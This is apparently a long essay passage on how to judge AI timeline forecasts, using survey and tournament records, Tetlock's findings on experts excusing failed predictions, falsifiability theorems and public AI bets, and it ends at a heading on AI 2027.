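The simulation treats the milestones as independent, although progress in one area of AI usually goes with progress in others. Suppose twenty milestones each have a 20% chance of arriving. If they are independent, the chance that none arrives is 1.2%. If there is a 20% chance that they all succeed or fail together, and they are otherwise independent, the chance that none arrives is 17%. The expected number is four in both cases. Assuming independence therefore makes the range too narrow, and the test rejects forecasts too often. The survey forecasts passed even with this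 assumption, and allowing for correlation would have made them harder to reject.

The total also hides large errors in the individual dates, since a count can come out right when forecasters give too much probability to some milestones and too little to others. One of the two milestones reached was outplaying professional testers on all Atari games, which DeepMind announced in March 2020. The 2016 group's median for that was late 2033, and even the 2019 group, answering five or six months before the announcement, said 2024. The other was poker, which was reached in July 2019, about two years before the 2016 median. AI had still not won at *Angry Birds*, the milestone both groups expected first.

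Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when each milestone would be feasible for a well-resourced laboratory, but the test counted only milestones that someone had publicly achieved. For example, Zhang and colleagues thought language models might already be able to write a good college history essay, but they knew of nobody who had checked. Counting one or two such milestones would have closed most of the gap between 3.92 and 2.

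### Older predictions and the fixed distance

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also expected computers to write music that critics would value, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. The chess milestone took 39 years rather than ten, with IBM's Deep Blue beating the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon and Newell gave no probabilities, so nobody can score their forecasts properly.

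Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala asked in 2012 whether people always place human-level AI at about the same distance in the future. They collected 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s, and in over a third of them, AI was 16 to 25 years away. The predictions came from different people, and those who thought AI was a century away had less reason to publish a date, so this pattern may not mean that forecasters keep pushing the date back.

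Surveying the same people twice is more revealing. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 researchers who had answered in 2016 and found that their combined median for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people had moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years. The milestone's absence during those years explains almost none of the change, because in 2016 the group had given it less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2025. Either the researchers changed their minds or the shift was noise, and with so few people it was not statistically significant. The medians of the full 2016 and 2019 samples were only two years apart, at 2058 and 2060.

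The forecast date then moved earlier, to 2047 in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Researchers as a group put the milestone about 42 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023, though the comparison is rough because methods of combining their answers differ.

### The record since 2022

Since 2022, most forecasters who answered precise questions about AI capabilities have underestimated how fast they would advance. The study with the clearest design is a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

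| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The log scores total 15 bits for the superforecasters and 9 for the experts. If the four results were independent, they would shift the odds in favor of the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on how fast language models improved in the same three years, so the true factor is much smaller. On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' forecast fails at a 5% threshold because the milestone came too early.

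Over all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

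Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but the medians still did no better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

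Forecasters who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of whom came from an AI newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, which allows a direct check of calibration.

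| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% (first given as 66.3%) | 86% |
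| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

On average, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome. This is only weak evidence of excellent calibration, because the 906 ranges concern just seven outcomes and everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same event.

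The forecasters overestimated public concern and scores on SWE-bench Verified, underestimated revenue and scores on Cybench and OSWorld, and were nearly exact on the other two measures. Their worst error was on revenue, which many respondents assumed would double or triple in a year but which grew about 4.8 times. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

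The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answers new questions every month, has forecast slower progress. In November and December 2025, its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median forecast. However, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three.

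In spring 2026, the expert panel forecast that AI would manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. The panel's forecast was soon out of date, because the record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April and METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before it closed. For eight-hour tasks, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Extending the trend would put the date in early 2027, even at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every 210 days (measured at 50% reliability), since getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings.

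The superforecasters seem to have noticed that they were behind. Their average rating of AI's likely impact on society by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale between summer 2025 and spring 2026, about twice as much as the experts' did.

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared the groups' forecasts over the previous eighteen months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace of progress the most, and that AI researchers had done better but still underestimated it. Company leaders had mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months fits that rule if one accepts Redwood Research's later estimate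 of 9 to 15 months.

| Who | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together at $90 billion annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematical problem around 2054 | Apparently done in September 2026, but not yet validated |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
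| Company leaders | Various advances within six months | Within six to eighteen months |

If the proof survives checking, the researchers' median was 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says his forecasts were too slow mainly because he often put his numbers halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, but it did. He and most other forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

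His judgement of company leaders is looser than the tournament's scores, because executives rarely give probabilities and a forecast can easily satisfy a rule that treats "six months" as anything up to eighteen months.

### Which forecasts get graded

AI Forecast Ledger would give a reader the impression that AI forecasters expect progress much too soon. The site logs what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. In its issue of 4 September 2026, five of its 11 claims had been settled, and only one of those had come true. The four misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

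The one correct prediction was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance. If the site had logged the opposite claim, that AI would not win gold by then, it would have recorded a miss by someone who expected progress to be slower than it was. But predictions that something won't happen for a while seldom make headlines, so a list of widely publicized predictions mostly leaves them out.

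Deadlines add to the bias because predictions that AI will do something within a year are settled while predictions that it will take a decade are still open. The site lists Yann LeCun's prediction that human-level AI is about ten years away, for example, but it can't be confirmed until the 2030s. Until then, the settled claims will come disproportionately from people who expected things to happen soon.

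A hit rate without probabilities doesn't test calibration either. Calibrated forecasters who gave each event a 20% chance would see about one in five happen. Musk and Altman presumably thought their predictions were more likely than that, but someone can take Yudkowsky's side of a bet just because they think the event is more likely than their opponent does.

The hit rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only five results. If the claims were independent draws from a larger population, a 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate would run from about 1% to 72%. A lenient judge might count Amodei's forecast as a hit, which would double the rate from 20% to 40%. The list of claims also changes. Three weeks earlier, AI Forecast Ledger had listed 12 claims, with the same five settled.

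The surveys in which forecasters expected slower progress than occurred also have selection problems. Many of their questions are about benchmarks, and designers usually build a new benchmark from tasks that current systems fail but that they think are worth attempting soon. Companies then train for it. Respondents in the 2025 survey pointed out that Anthropic often put SWE-bench Verified first when announcing a model. On some questions unrelated to benchmarks, forecasters expected more public concern about technology, more carbon capture and cheaper hydrogen than there turned out to be.

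The results also depend on the period. AI researchers asked in 2016 expected about twice as many milestones by January 2022 as arrived, while those asked in 2022 and afterwards underestimated what came next. Todd's eighteen months fall entirely within the period of faster progress, so they don't show that AI researchers generally underestimate progress, or justify correcting all their future forecasts on that basis. The best protection against such mistakes is to fix the questions before anyone knows the answers and then score all of them, as the 2022 tournament did, though the results still depend on who wrote the questions.

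### From one year to ten

Nearly all these scores come from forecasts made one to three years ahead. The dates that matter most in AI timelines are often ten or more years away, and someone who correctly predicts next year's test results may not be any better at predicting what happens by 2036.

Forecasting skill can persist many months ahead. A 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Consistent errors can also be informative. If a group underestimates AI progress over three years because it expects trends to slow down, and its forecast date of 2040 rests on the same expectation, there is good reason to suspect that 2040 is too late.

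Attempts to link short-run accuracy to long-run views have found almost no relationship. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the major risks by 2100. The 2025 survey looked at dates rather than risks. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but chance easily explains the difference.

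Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about what the scores mean. One thinks that a system with near-perfect scores could soon automate research, while the other thinks that the remaining skills will take decades. A year of rising scores is equally likely under both views, so the likelihood ratio is one and neither should change their timeline. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that researchers' predicted dates for nearer milestones were not significantly correlated with their predicted dates for human-level AI.

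A record of ten-year forecasts also takes a long time to build. Someone who makes one each year for a decade must wait twenty years for all the results, and the forecast periods overlap so much that a single surprise could make most of the forecasts wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe this as slow feedback on accuracy, combined with a lack of good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes.

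In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, on questions that had all resolved by that month. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says it is still unclear how far such success carries over to other kinds of question. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on how one event would change the chance of another, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench, a test for human and AI forecasters, includes questions that run from a week to ten years. Forecasts on the longest questions cannot be scored for a decade.

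Short-run accuracy deserves most weight when the long-run forecast relies on the same quantity. If someone derives a date of 2032 from the growth in the length of tasks AI can do, several years of correct predictions about that growth support extrapolating it. But they aren't evidence that a system able to do tasks of a certain length could replace researchers, which the argument also assumes.

The 2022 tournament will offer a longer test in 2030, when its next group of questions comes due. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of 9, but if he hasn't, they will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09, and the question will provide almost no evidence about which group forecast better, even after eight years.

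## How forecasts escape refutation and what prevents it

People whose predictions fail often keep the beliefs behind them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this for almost 20 years by asking experts on politics and economics for forecasts and going back to them once the results were in. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election.

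For part of the study, Tetlock also collected the inputs to Bayes' theorem. He asked experts how sure they were of their own reading of the situation, how likely the outcomes were if that reading was right, and how likely they were if the main rival reading was right. The answers determined in advance how much confidence each expert should lose after a surprise.

Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a view that gives some event a 90% chance, while the rival view gives it 40%, and the event doesn't happen. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.6, or one to six, so the expert's confidence should fall from 80% to 40%. The experts Tetlock studied changed their confidence much less than their own figures required. He placed them on a scale from hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, to foxes, who piece together many small ones. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005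 book about the study, reports that foxes who had been wrong made 59% of the required change on average, and hedgehogs made 19%. This table applies those averages to the expert in the example, after the first miss and a second of the same kind.

| Confidence in the expert's own view | Before | After one miss | After two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' theorem | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Fox | 80% | 56% | 34% |
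| Hedgehog | 80% | 72% | 64% |

Hedgehogs were much more responsive when they had been right, moving 80% of the required distance while foxes moved 60%. The invented expert thinks the event 80% likely overall. By Bayes' theorem, their confidence should rise by 10 points if it happens and fall by 40 if it doesn't, so the expected change is zero, as conservation of expected evidence requires. A hedgehog's confidence would rise by 8 points or fall by slightly less than 8, although the rise is four times as likely. Hedgehogs can therefore expect to gain about 5 points of confidence from each question. A fox's expected gains and losses nearly cancel, so foxes learn too slowly but without a bias towards their own views.

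Some hedgehogs even became more confident after a failure. The best-known account of such a reaction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and predicted that a catastrophic flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. According to the book, the group became more fervent when no flood came and began to look for converts. Thomas Kelly, who read Festinger's newly opened papers, argued in a 2025 article, *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, that this account is false. He found that the group had sought converts well before the date, that it soon dissolved, and that Martin recanted. The researchers had also interfered, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. The book is therefore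 poor evidence that a missed AI date will make believers more convinced. Tetlock's results, which come from hundreds of people, suggest that most believers will become less convinced, but by less than they should.

### Seven defences

Tetlock's experts had reasons for changing their minds so little, and LeCompte lists seven kinds. Each is shown here with an invented AI example and what would make it a fair reason.

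| Defence | After a missed AI date | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast were not met | "I assumed that nobody would pause" | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand |
| An unlikely shock interfered | "A war cut off the supply of chips" | The milestone was on course until the shock |
| It almost happened | "AI can do all but the last few research tasks" | Such a near miss was more likely under the forecast than under rival views |
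| Only the timing was off | "It will come in 2029 instead" | The original forecast left room for 2029 |
| Nobody can predict such things | "Research is full of surprises" | The original forecast was wide enough to reflect this |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn too early than too late" | The forecaster had kept the warning separate from the probability |
| It was bad luck | "The other 10% happened" | About nine in ten of the forecaster's 90% forecasts come true |

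The third defence was popular among experts on the Soviet Union. Some of them had predicted in 1988 that the Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They later pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Some who had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa said it would have continued if not for two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

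Tetlock acknowledged that each of these defences is logically sound and might have been right in a given case. But the pattern of their use suggested bias. Experts who had been more confident used more defences, and those who relied on them heavily tended not to change their confidence at all, while mistaken experts who didn't use them did. As Collins notes, experts often asked for credit for their own near misses, but almost nobody proposed the same leniency for a rival. When Tetlock gave partial credit for near misses, it helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but they caught up with the foxes only if he made the adjustments implausibly large.

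A near miss in AI can be scored like an intermediate milestone. Suppose the deadline for fully automated AI research passes when AI is doing 90% of the work. If the forecast made that much progress four times as likely as a rival view did, the odds should move by a factor of four in its favour. The failure to reach 100% then counts against it separately, by an amount that depends on the probability, under each view, that AI would reach 90% but get no further by the deadline. Someone who defends the forecast as "almost" right wants to count only the first update.

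### When only the timing was wrong

"Wrong only on timing" is a strange defence of a timeline, because a timeline is a prediction about timing. The claim that the milestone will eventually arrive is separate, and forecasters with rival timelines usually agree on it. If one forecaster says 2027, another says 2045, and the milestone arrives in 2032, both were right that it would come. To judge who forecast better, we need to know how much probability each had put on dates around 2032.

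The reply is fair if the original distribution left enough room for later dates. The invented forecast from the start of 2025 gave 50% to arrival by the end of 2027 and another 25% to arrival in 2028 or 2029. If the milestone arrives in 2029, the forecaster can truthfully say that it came somewhat later than the median but well within their range. Someone who gave 95% to arrival by the end of 2027 could give the same reply, but they left only 5% for all later dates and should explain what they got wrong about the first three years.

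Missed forecasts still count after a forecaster sets a new date. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within two years, and repeats that forecast after each miss, three misses in a row should happen only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). We can multiply the probabilities because each forecast is conditional on the earlier misses. Had the forecaster said 50% each time, the chance of three misses would be one in eight, so the result would not be surprising.

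Multiplying the probabilities of successive misses requires numbers, and the people who move dates most publicly seldom give any. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen no later than 2027. If "probably" meant 70% and "no later than" meant 95%, the probability of missing both the 2025 and 2027 dates would be 1.5%. If he meant 55% and 70%, it would be about 14%.

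The timing defence is empty if the forecaster would offer it after missing any date. One can test this by asking them, when they announce a new date, by when they would stop blaming the timing if the milestone still hadn't arrived. A forecaster with a full distribution can answer immediately, because the answer is the refutation date. A forecaster who can't answer is now claiming only that the milestone will arrive eventually.

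### Revision and rescue

Scientists also change their theories after failed predictions, and they are often right to. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the place he had calculated. He later proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein's general relativity accounted for the orbit without it.

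The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's account of refutation was too simple, and in 1970 he proposed judging a series of theories instead of a single one. He argued that a research programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters won't give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that nobody would otherwise expect, and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures. The predictions of the planets Neptune and Vulcan were equally bold, but only Neptune was found, so only that prediction counted in favour of Newton's theory.

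For a believer in short timelines, the hard core might be that present methods, with more computing power, will soon automate AI research. The protective belt includes estimates of spending, of the trend in what AI can do, and of how hard the last few research skills are for AI to learn. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the believer can add two years to the forecast. They could instead say that AI fell short because it forgets what it learns on a long project, that companies will fix this in 2028, and that the length of task AI can manage will then double every two months. Critics can check the second reply well before the new date.

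Likelihood ratios measure how much a successful prediction supports a revised view. Suppose the believer's original view gave the milestone an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the sceptic's gave it 20%. The miss divides the odds on the believer's view by four. The believer then revises the view and gives the faster doubling a 70% chance, while the sceptic gives it 10%. If it happens, the odds rise by a factor of seven, which leaves the revised view better supported than the old one was before the miss. If it doesn't, the odds fall by a further factor of three. Had the sceptic also given it 70%, the result would not have changed the odds. This calculation slightly overstates the support for the revised view, because the believer could have repaired the old view in several ways, and the chosen repair should start with only a share of the credence that the old view had left.

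Sceptics need to meet the same standard when they change their criterion for "real" intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a single game in 1996, he concluded that chess required less thought than he had supposed. His revision was progressive because it implied that a champion chess program should be useless at most other things, as Deep Blue was.

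A sceptic's position is degenerating if they answer each new achievement with "that isn't real intelligence" and never name a task that would count. They can avoid this by saying what the next systems will still fail to do, and for how long. ARC Prize did part of this by saying in advance that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so it followed its own rule when it later declined to announce AGI. But it had also expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, and it should record that forecast as a miss.

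A sceptic who changes the definition of a milestone is still accountable for the forecast they made under the old one, though they may have good reasons for thinking the old bar was too low. If they gave AI a 5% chance of passing the old bar by a certain date, and a rival gave it 50%, then AI passing it by that date multiplies the odds that the rival's view is right, relative to the sceptic's, by ten.

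Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme, because such a programme can recover. Paul Feyerabend argued that without a limit, Lakatos's test had no force. Lakatos replied that people may reasonably stay with a programme that is doing badly, as long as they don't deny its record. For a forecaster, this means publishing the old dates and probabilities next to the new ones.

### An expert who knows nothing

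Critics often demand that forecasters rule something out, on Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. But people who know nothing can meet that demand with very little risk of being proved wrong. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, show this with an urn that contains balls of up to n colours. Alice will draw one ball. Bob says he has seen inside the urn, and Alice wants to pay for his knowledge without paying an impostor. She offers him a fee if he declares at least one colour impossible, but will fine him if she draws a colour he ruled out.

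Suppose there are 20 colours, the fee is $600 and the fine is $10,000. Bob knows nothing about the urn. If he always says "red", he will certainly pay the fine when every ball is red. If he picks a colour at random instead, there is a one in 20 chance that he names the colour Alice draws, whatever the urn contains. His expected fine is then $500, so he makes an average profit of $100.

Alice could lower the fee to $400. An impostor would then expect to lose $100, but so would an honest expert who had seen equal numbers of all 20 colours in the urn. The least common of n colours never has a probability above 1/n. The fee must therefore be at least 1/n of the fine for an honest expert to take the contract whatever the urn contains, and at that fee an impostor can take it too.

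A pundit could pick one of the next 20 years at random and predict that an AI milestone will not arrive in that year. The prediction is precise and refutable, but it has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Even if nobody picks at random, when twenty people each rule out a different year, at least nineteen will be right, and some of them may become known for their foresight.

The general theorem covers theories about an endless series of events. Olszewski and Sandroni call such a theory falsifiable if, whatever has happened so far, it rules out some future sequence of events. They prove that an ignorant expert can choose among falsifiable theories at random and make a profit on average, for any fee and any fine, however the events turn out.

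Coin tosses show how the trick works. Bob picks a random sequence of ten heads and tails and declares that the first ten tosses will not come out that way. He does the same with a sequence of 11 for the next 11 tosses, then with 12, and so on for ever. The chance that Alice ever sees a forbidden sequence is at most

1/2^10 + 1/2^11 + 1/2^12 + … = 1/512

If the fine is more than 512 times the fee, he starts with a longer sequence.

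Most of the theorem's assumptions are unfavourable to Bob, the impostor. Alice never stops testing, and she can make the fine as large as she likes. Bob must choose his whole theory at the start, gives distant fines as much weight as immediate ones, and judges each strategy by its worst possible outcome. He still profits because he can choose what his theory rules out and because Alice has no opinion about which theories are plausible. The theorem covers only strict refutation.

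Rewarding success instead of punishing failure doesn't help. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a contract that pays experts only when the data agree with their theories can't keep impostors out. This result holds under a fairly demanding condition, which requires payments in the distant future to be small. Under a milder condition, they prove that such a contract gives an ignorant expert no reason to learn, however little learning costs.

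They do find a contract that works. In their example, Alice observes swans, and each theory gives the probabilities of white and non-white ones. Every theory has some number m for which it gives at most a 1% chance that the first non-white swan will appear after m or more white ones. Alice pays the forecaster a fee, and the forecaster pays her a fine if this happens. The fee is 2% of the fine, so an expert who knows the true probabilities expects to gain. An impostor can choose at random among theories with different values of m, but some run of white swans is long enough to exceed nearly all of them. If a non-white swan followed that run, the impostor would almost certainly owe the fine, so an impostor who plans for the worst will refuse the contract.

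The contract penalizes the forecaster for an event that is very improbable under the theory but not impossible, so it relies on a practical refutation. It is hard to use for AI because, if each white swan is a year without the milestone, Alice can collect only after the milestone has arrived, much later than the forecaster thought likely. Olszewski and Sandroni also concede that an impostor fails the test only in this one kind of history.

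### Making ignorance costly

Falsifiability works better if real experts can do research. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) gives an example in which an expert receives a fee of 250 to say which of two outcomes will not occur, and is fined 600 if it does. An impostor who picks at random has a one in two chance of being fined, and so expects to lose 50. A real expert may start out equally unsure, but can spend 50 on a test that is right three times in four. This lowers the expected fine to 150 and leaves an expected profit of 50. An expert who already thinks one outcome has less than a one in three chance can rule it out without the test and expect to make at least as much.

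So Alice can set a fine that keeps impostors out, because she no longer has to make the contract attractive to an expert who knows only that the outcomes are equally likely. This assumes that impostors judge a contract by its worst case and can't buy the same test. If impostors have beliefs that Alice doesn't know, no contract can attract every expert and exclude every impostor. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that she can exclude nearly all impostors if real experts can learn enough.

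Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, instead restricts what forecasters may say. He begins with a test that seems sensible but that an impostor can easily pass. A forecaster passes if their theory gave what happened a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible histories. An impostor can copy the benchmark, choose one history at random and redistribute all its probability among all the others. Every other history is then slightly more probable than under the benchmark, so the impostor passes at least 1,023 times in 1,024.

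The impostor can do this only if the test accepts any set of probabilities. Pomatto requires forecasts to belong to a paradigm, a set of theories that fits what people already know about the subject. In one paradigm, for example, each event might have the same unknown chance, as with tosses of a bent coin. A theory that rules out one history but is otherwise normal doesn't belong to that paradigm.

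Within a suitable paradigm, a likelihood-ratio test can separate experts from impostors. The tester imagines an outsider who spreads belief over all the theories in the paradigm and updates by Bayes' theorem. Forecasters pass if they gave what happened a higher probability than the outsider did. For the bent coin, the outsider might use Laplace's rule of succession, and a forecaster who knows the coin's true bias will beat the outsider over many tosses. An impostor has to commit to a particular bias and can't be sure of doing so. Pomatto proves that such a test exists whenever the outsider's average forecast is different enough from every theory in the paradigm. He also proves that, for a given amount of data and a given risk of rejecting a real expert, no other test is harder to game.

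A milestone has only one arrival date, which is too little data for this test. The test is better suited to quantities measured every few months, such as the length of task that AI can complete. For arrival dates, Davidson's forecast could serve as the outsider's forecast, because it ignores what AI systems can do. Someone who claims to know more than Davidson assumed should have given the actual date a higher probability than he did, although doing so once would prove little.

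### What to write down beforehand

The simplest way to prevent evasion is to state a probability. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, so an expert who says it can claim to have been right either way. Writing the number down also protects against faulty memory. Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, and people can't learn from mistakes they don't remember making. But forecasters who state a probability can still blame bad luck for a miss until there are many forecasts to compare.

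Dated intermediate predictions limit how long a forecaster can claim that only the timing was wrong. A forecaster who moves a milestone from 2027 to 2029 can say what should happen by the middle of 2028, so that critics can test the new forecast before 2029. Forecasters can still dismiss a missed step by saying that the milestone never depended on it. To prevent this, they can state in advance how likely the step is if the milestone is going to arrive on time, and how likely it is if the milestone is not.

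A forecaster can also say in advance what would refute the forecast. Ryan Greenblatt proposed such conditions for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, but Anthropic had not agreed to them and could reject them. If the company had written the conditions itself, it could have chosen events that were unlikely to happen whether or not it knew anything, as Bob does with the urn. It is better for a critic to draft the conditions and the forecaster to agree to them.

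The same document can list acceptable excuses, with a probability for each. A 90% forecast leaves only 10% for all of them together, and people who assign probabilities to detailed possibilities tend to exceed such a limit. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%. When he divided those outcomes into more detailed scenarios, the total rose to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes. A forecaster who gives a 90% forecast but lists a war, a pause, a chip shortage and a missing breakthrough at 10% each may really believe that the chance of missing the date is closer to 35% than to 10%.

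### What bets reveal

A bet fixes the terms before the event and gives someone else a reason to enforce them. It also reveals something about what the bettors believe, because someone who stakes $a to win $b expects to make money only if they think their chance of winning is above a/(a + b).

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000. In the test, judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. Under the terms of the bet, the machine competes with three people, and each of three judges interviews each of them for two hours. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must also rank at least as human as two of the three people. The bet remains open until the end of 2029, and the winner's money goes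 to charity.

The detail of those terms has already proved useful. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. Enthusiasts could reasonably say that a machine had passed a Turing test. But the bet specifies two-hour interviews, so Kurzweil can't claim the money for this result, and Kapor can't demand longer interviews if a machine does pass.

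The equal stakes in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet suggest only that each man thought his chance of winning was above 50%. Kurzweil's estimate could have been 51% or 99%. Either man might even have accepted slightly bad odds for the publicity or for the charity. And if a machine passes the Turing test, they may still disagree about whether it thinks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, involved no money but had more exact figures. In early 2022 they recorded how likely they thought it was that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with Christiano below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard with 35 points out of 42.

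Because Christiano and Yudkowsky had published probabilities, anyone can calculate how much the result should count. Christiano had given an AI an 8% chance of winning gold and Yudkowsky had given it 16%, so the win doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.1. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, and neither company's system solved it.

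Their wider dispute was whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. The gold medal came sooner than Christiano expected, but faster, steady progress could have produced it as easily as a jump could.

People who expect very powerful AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, have little use for money that arrives afterwards. They may refuse to bet on its arrival even at odds that match their beliefs, so a refusal is weak evidence that they don't mean what they say. They can instead bet on an earlier step, or ask the other side to pay at the start and promise to pay back more if the AI doesn't arrive by the agreed date.

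## The AI 2027 forecasts as a test case
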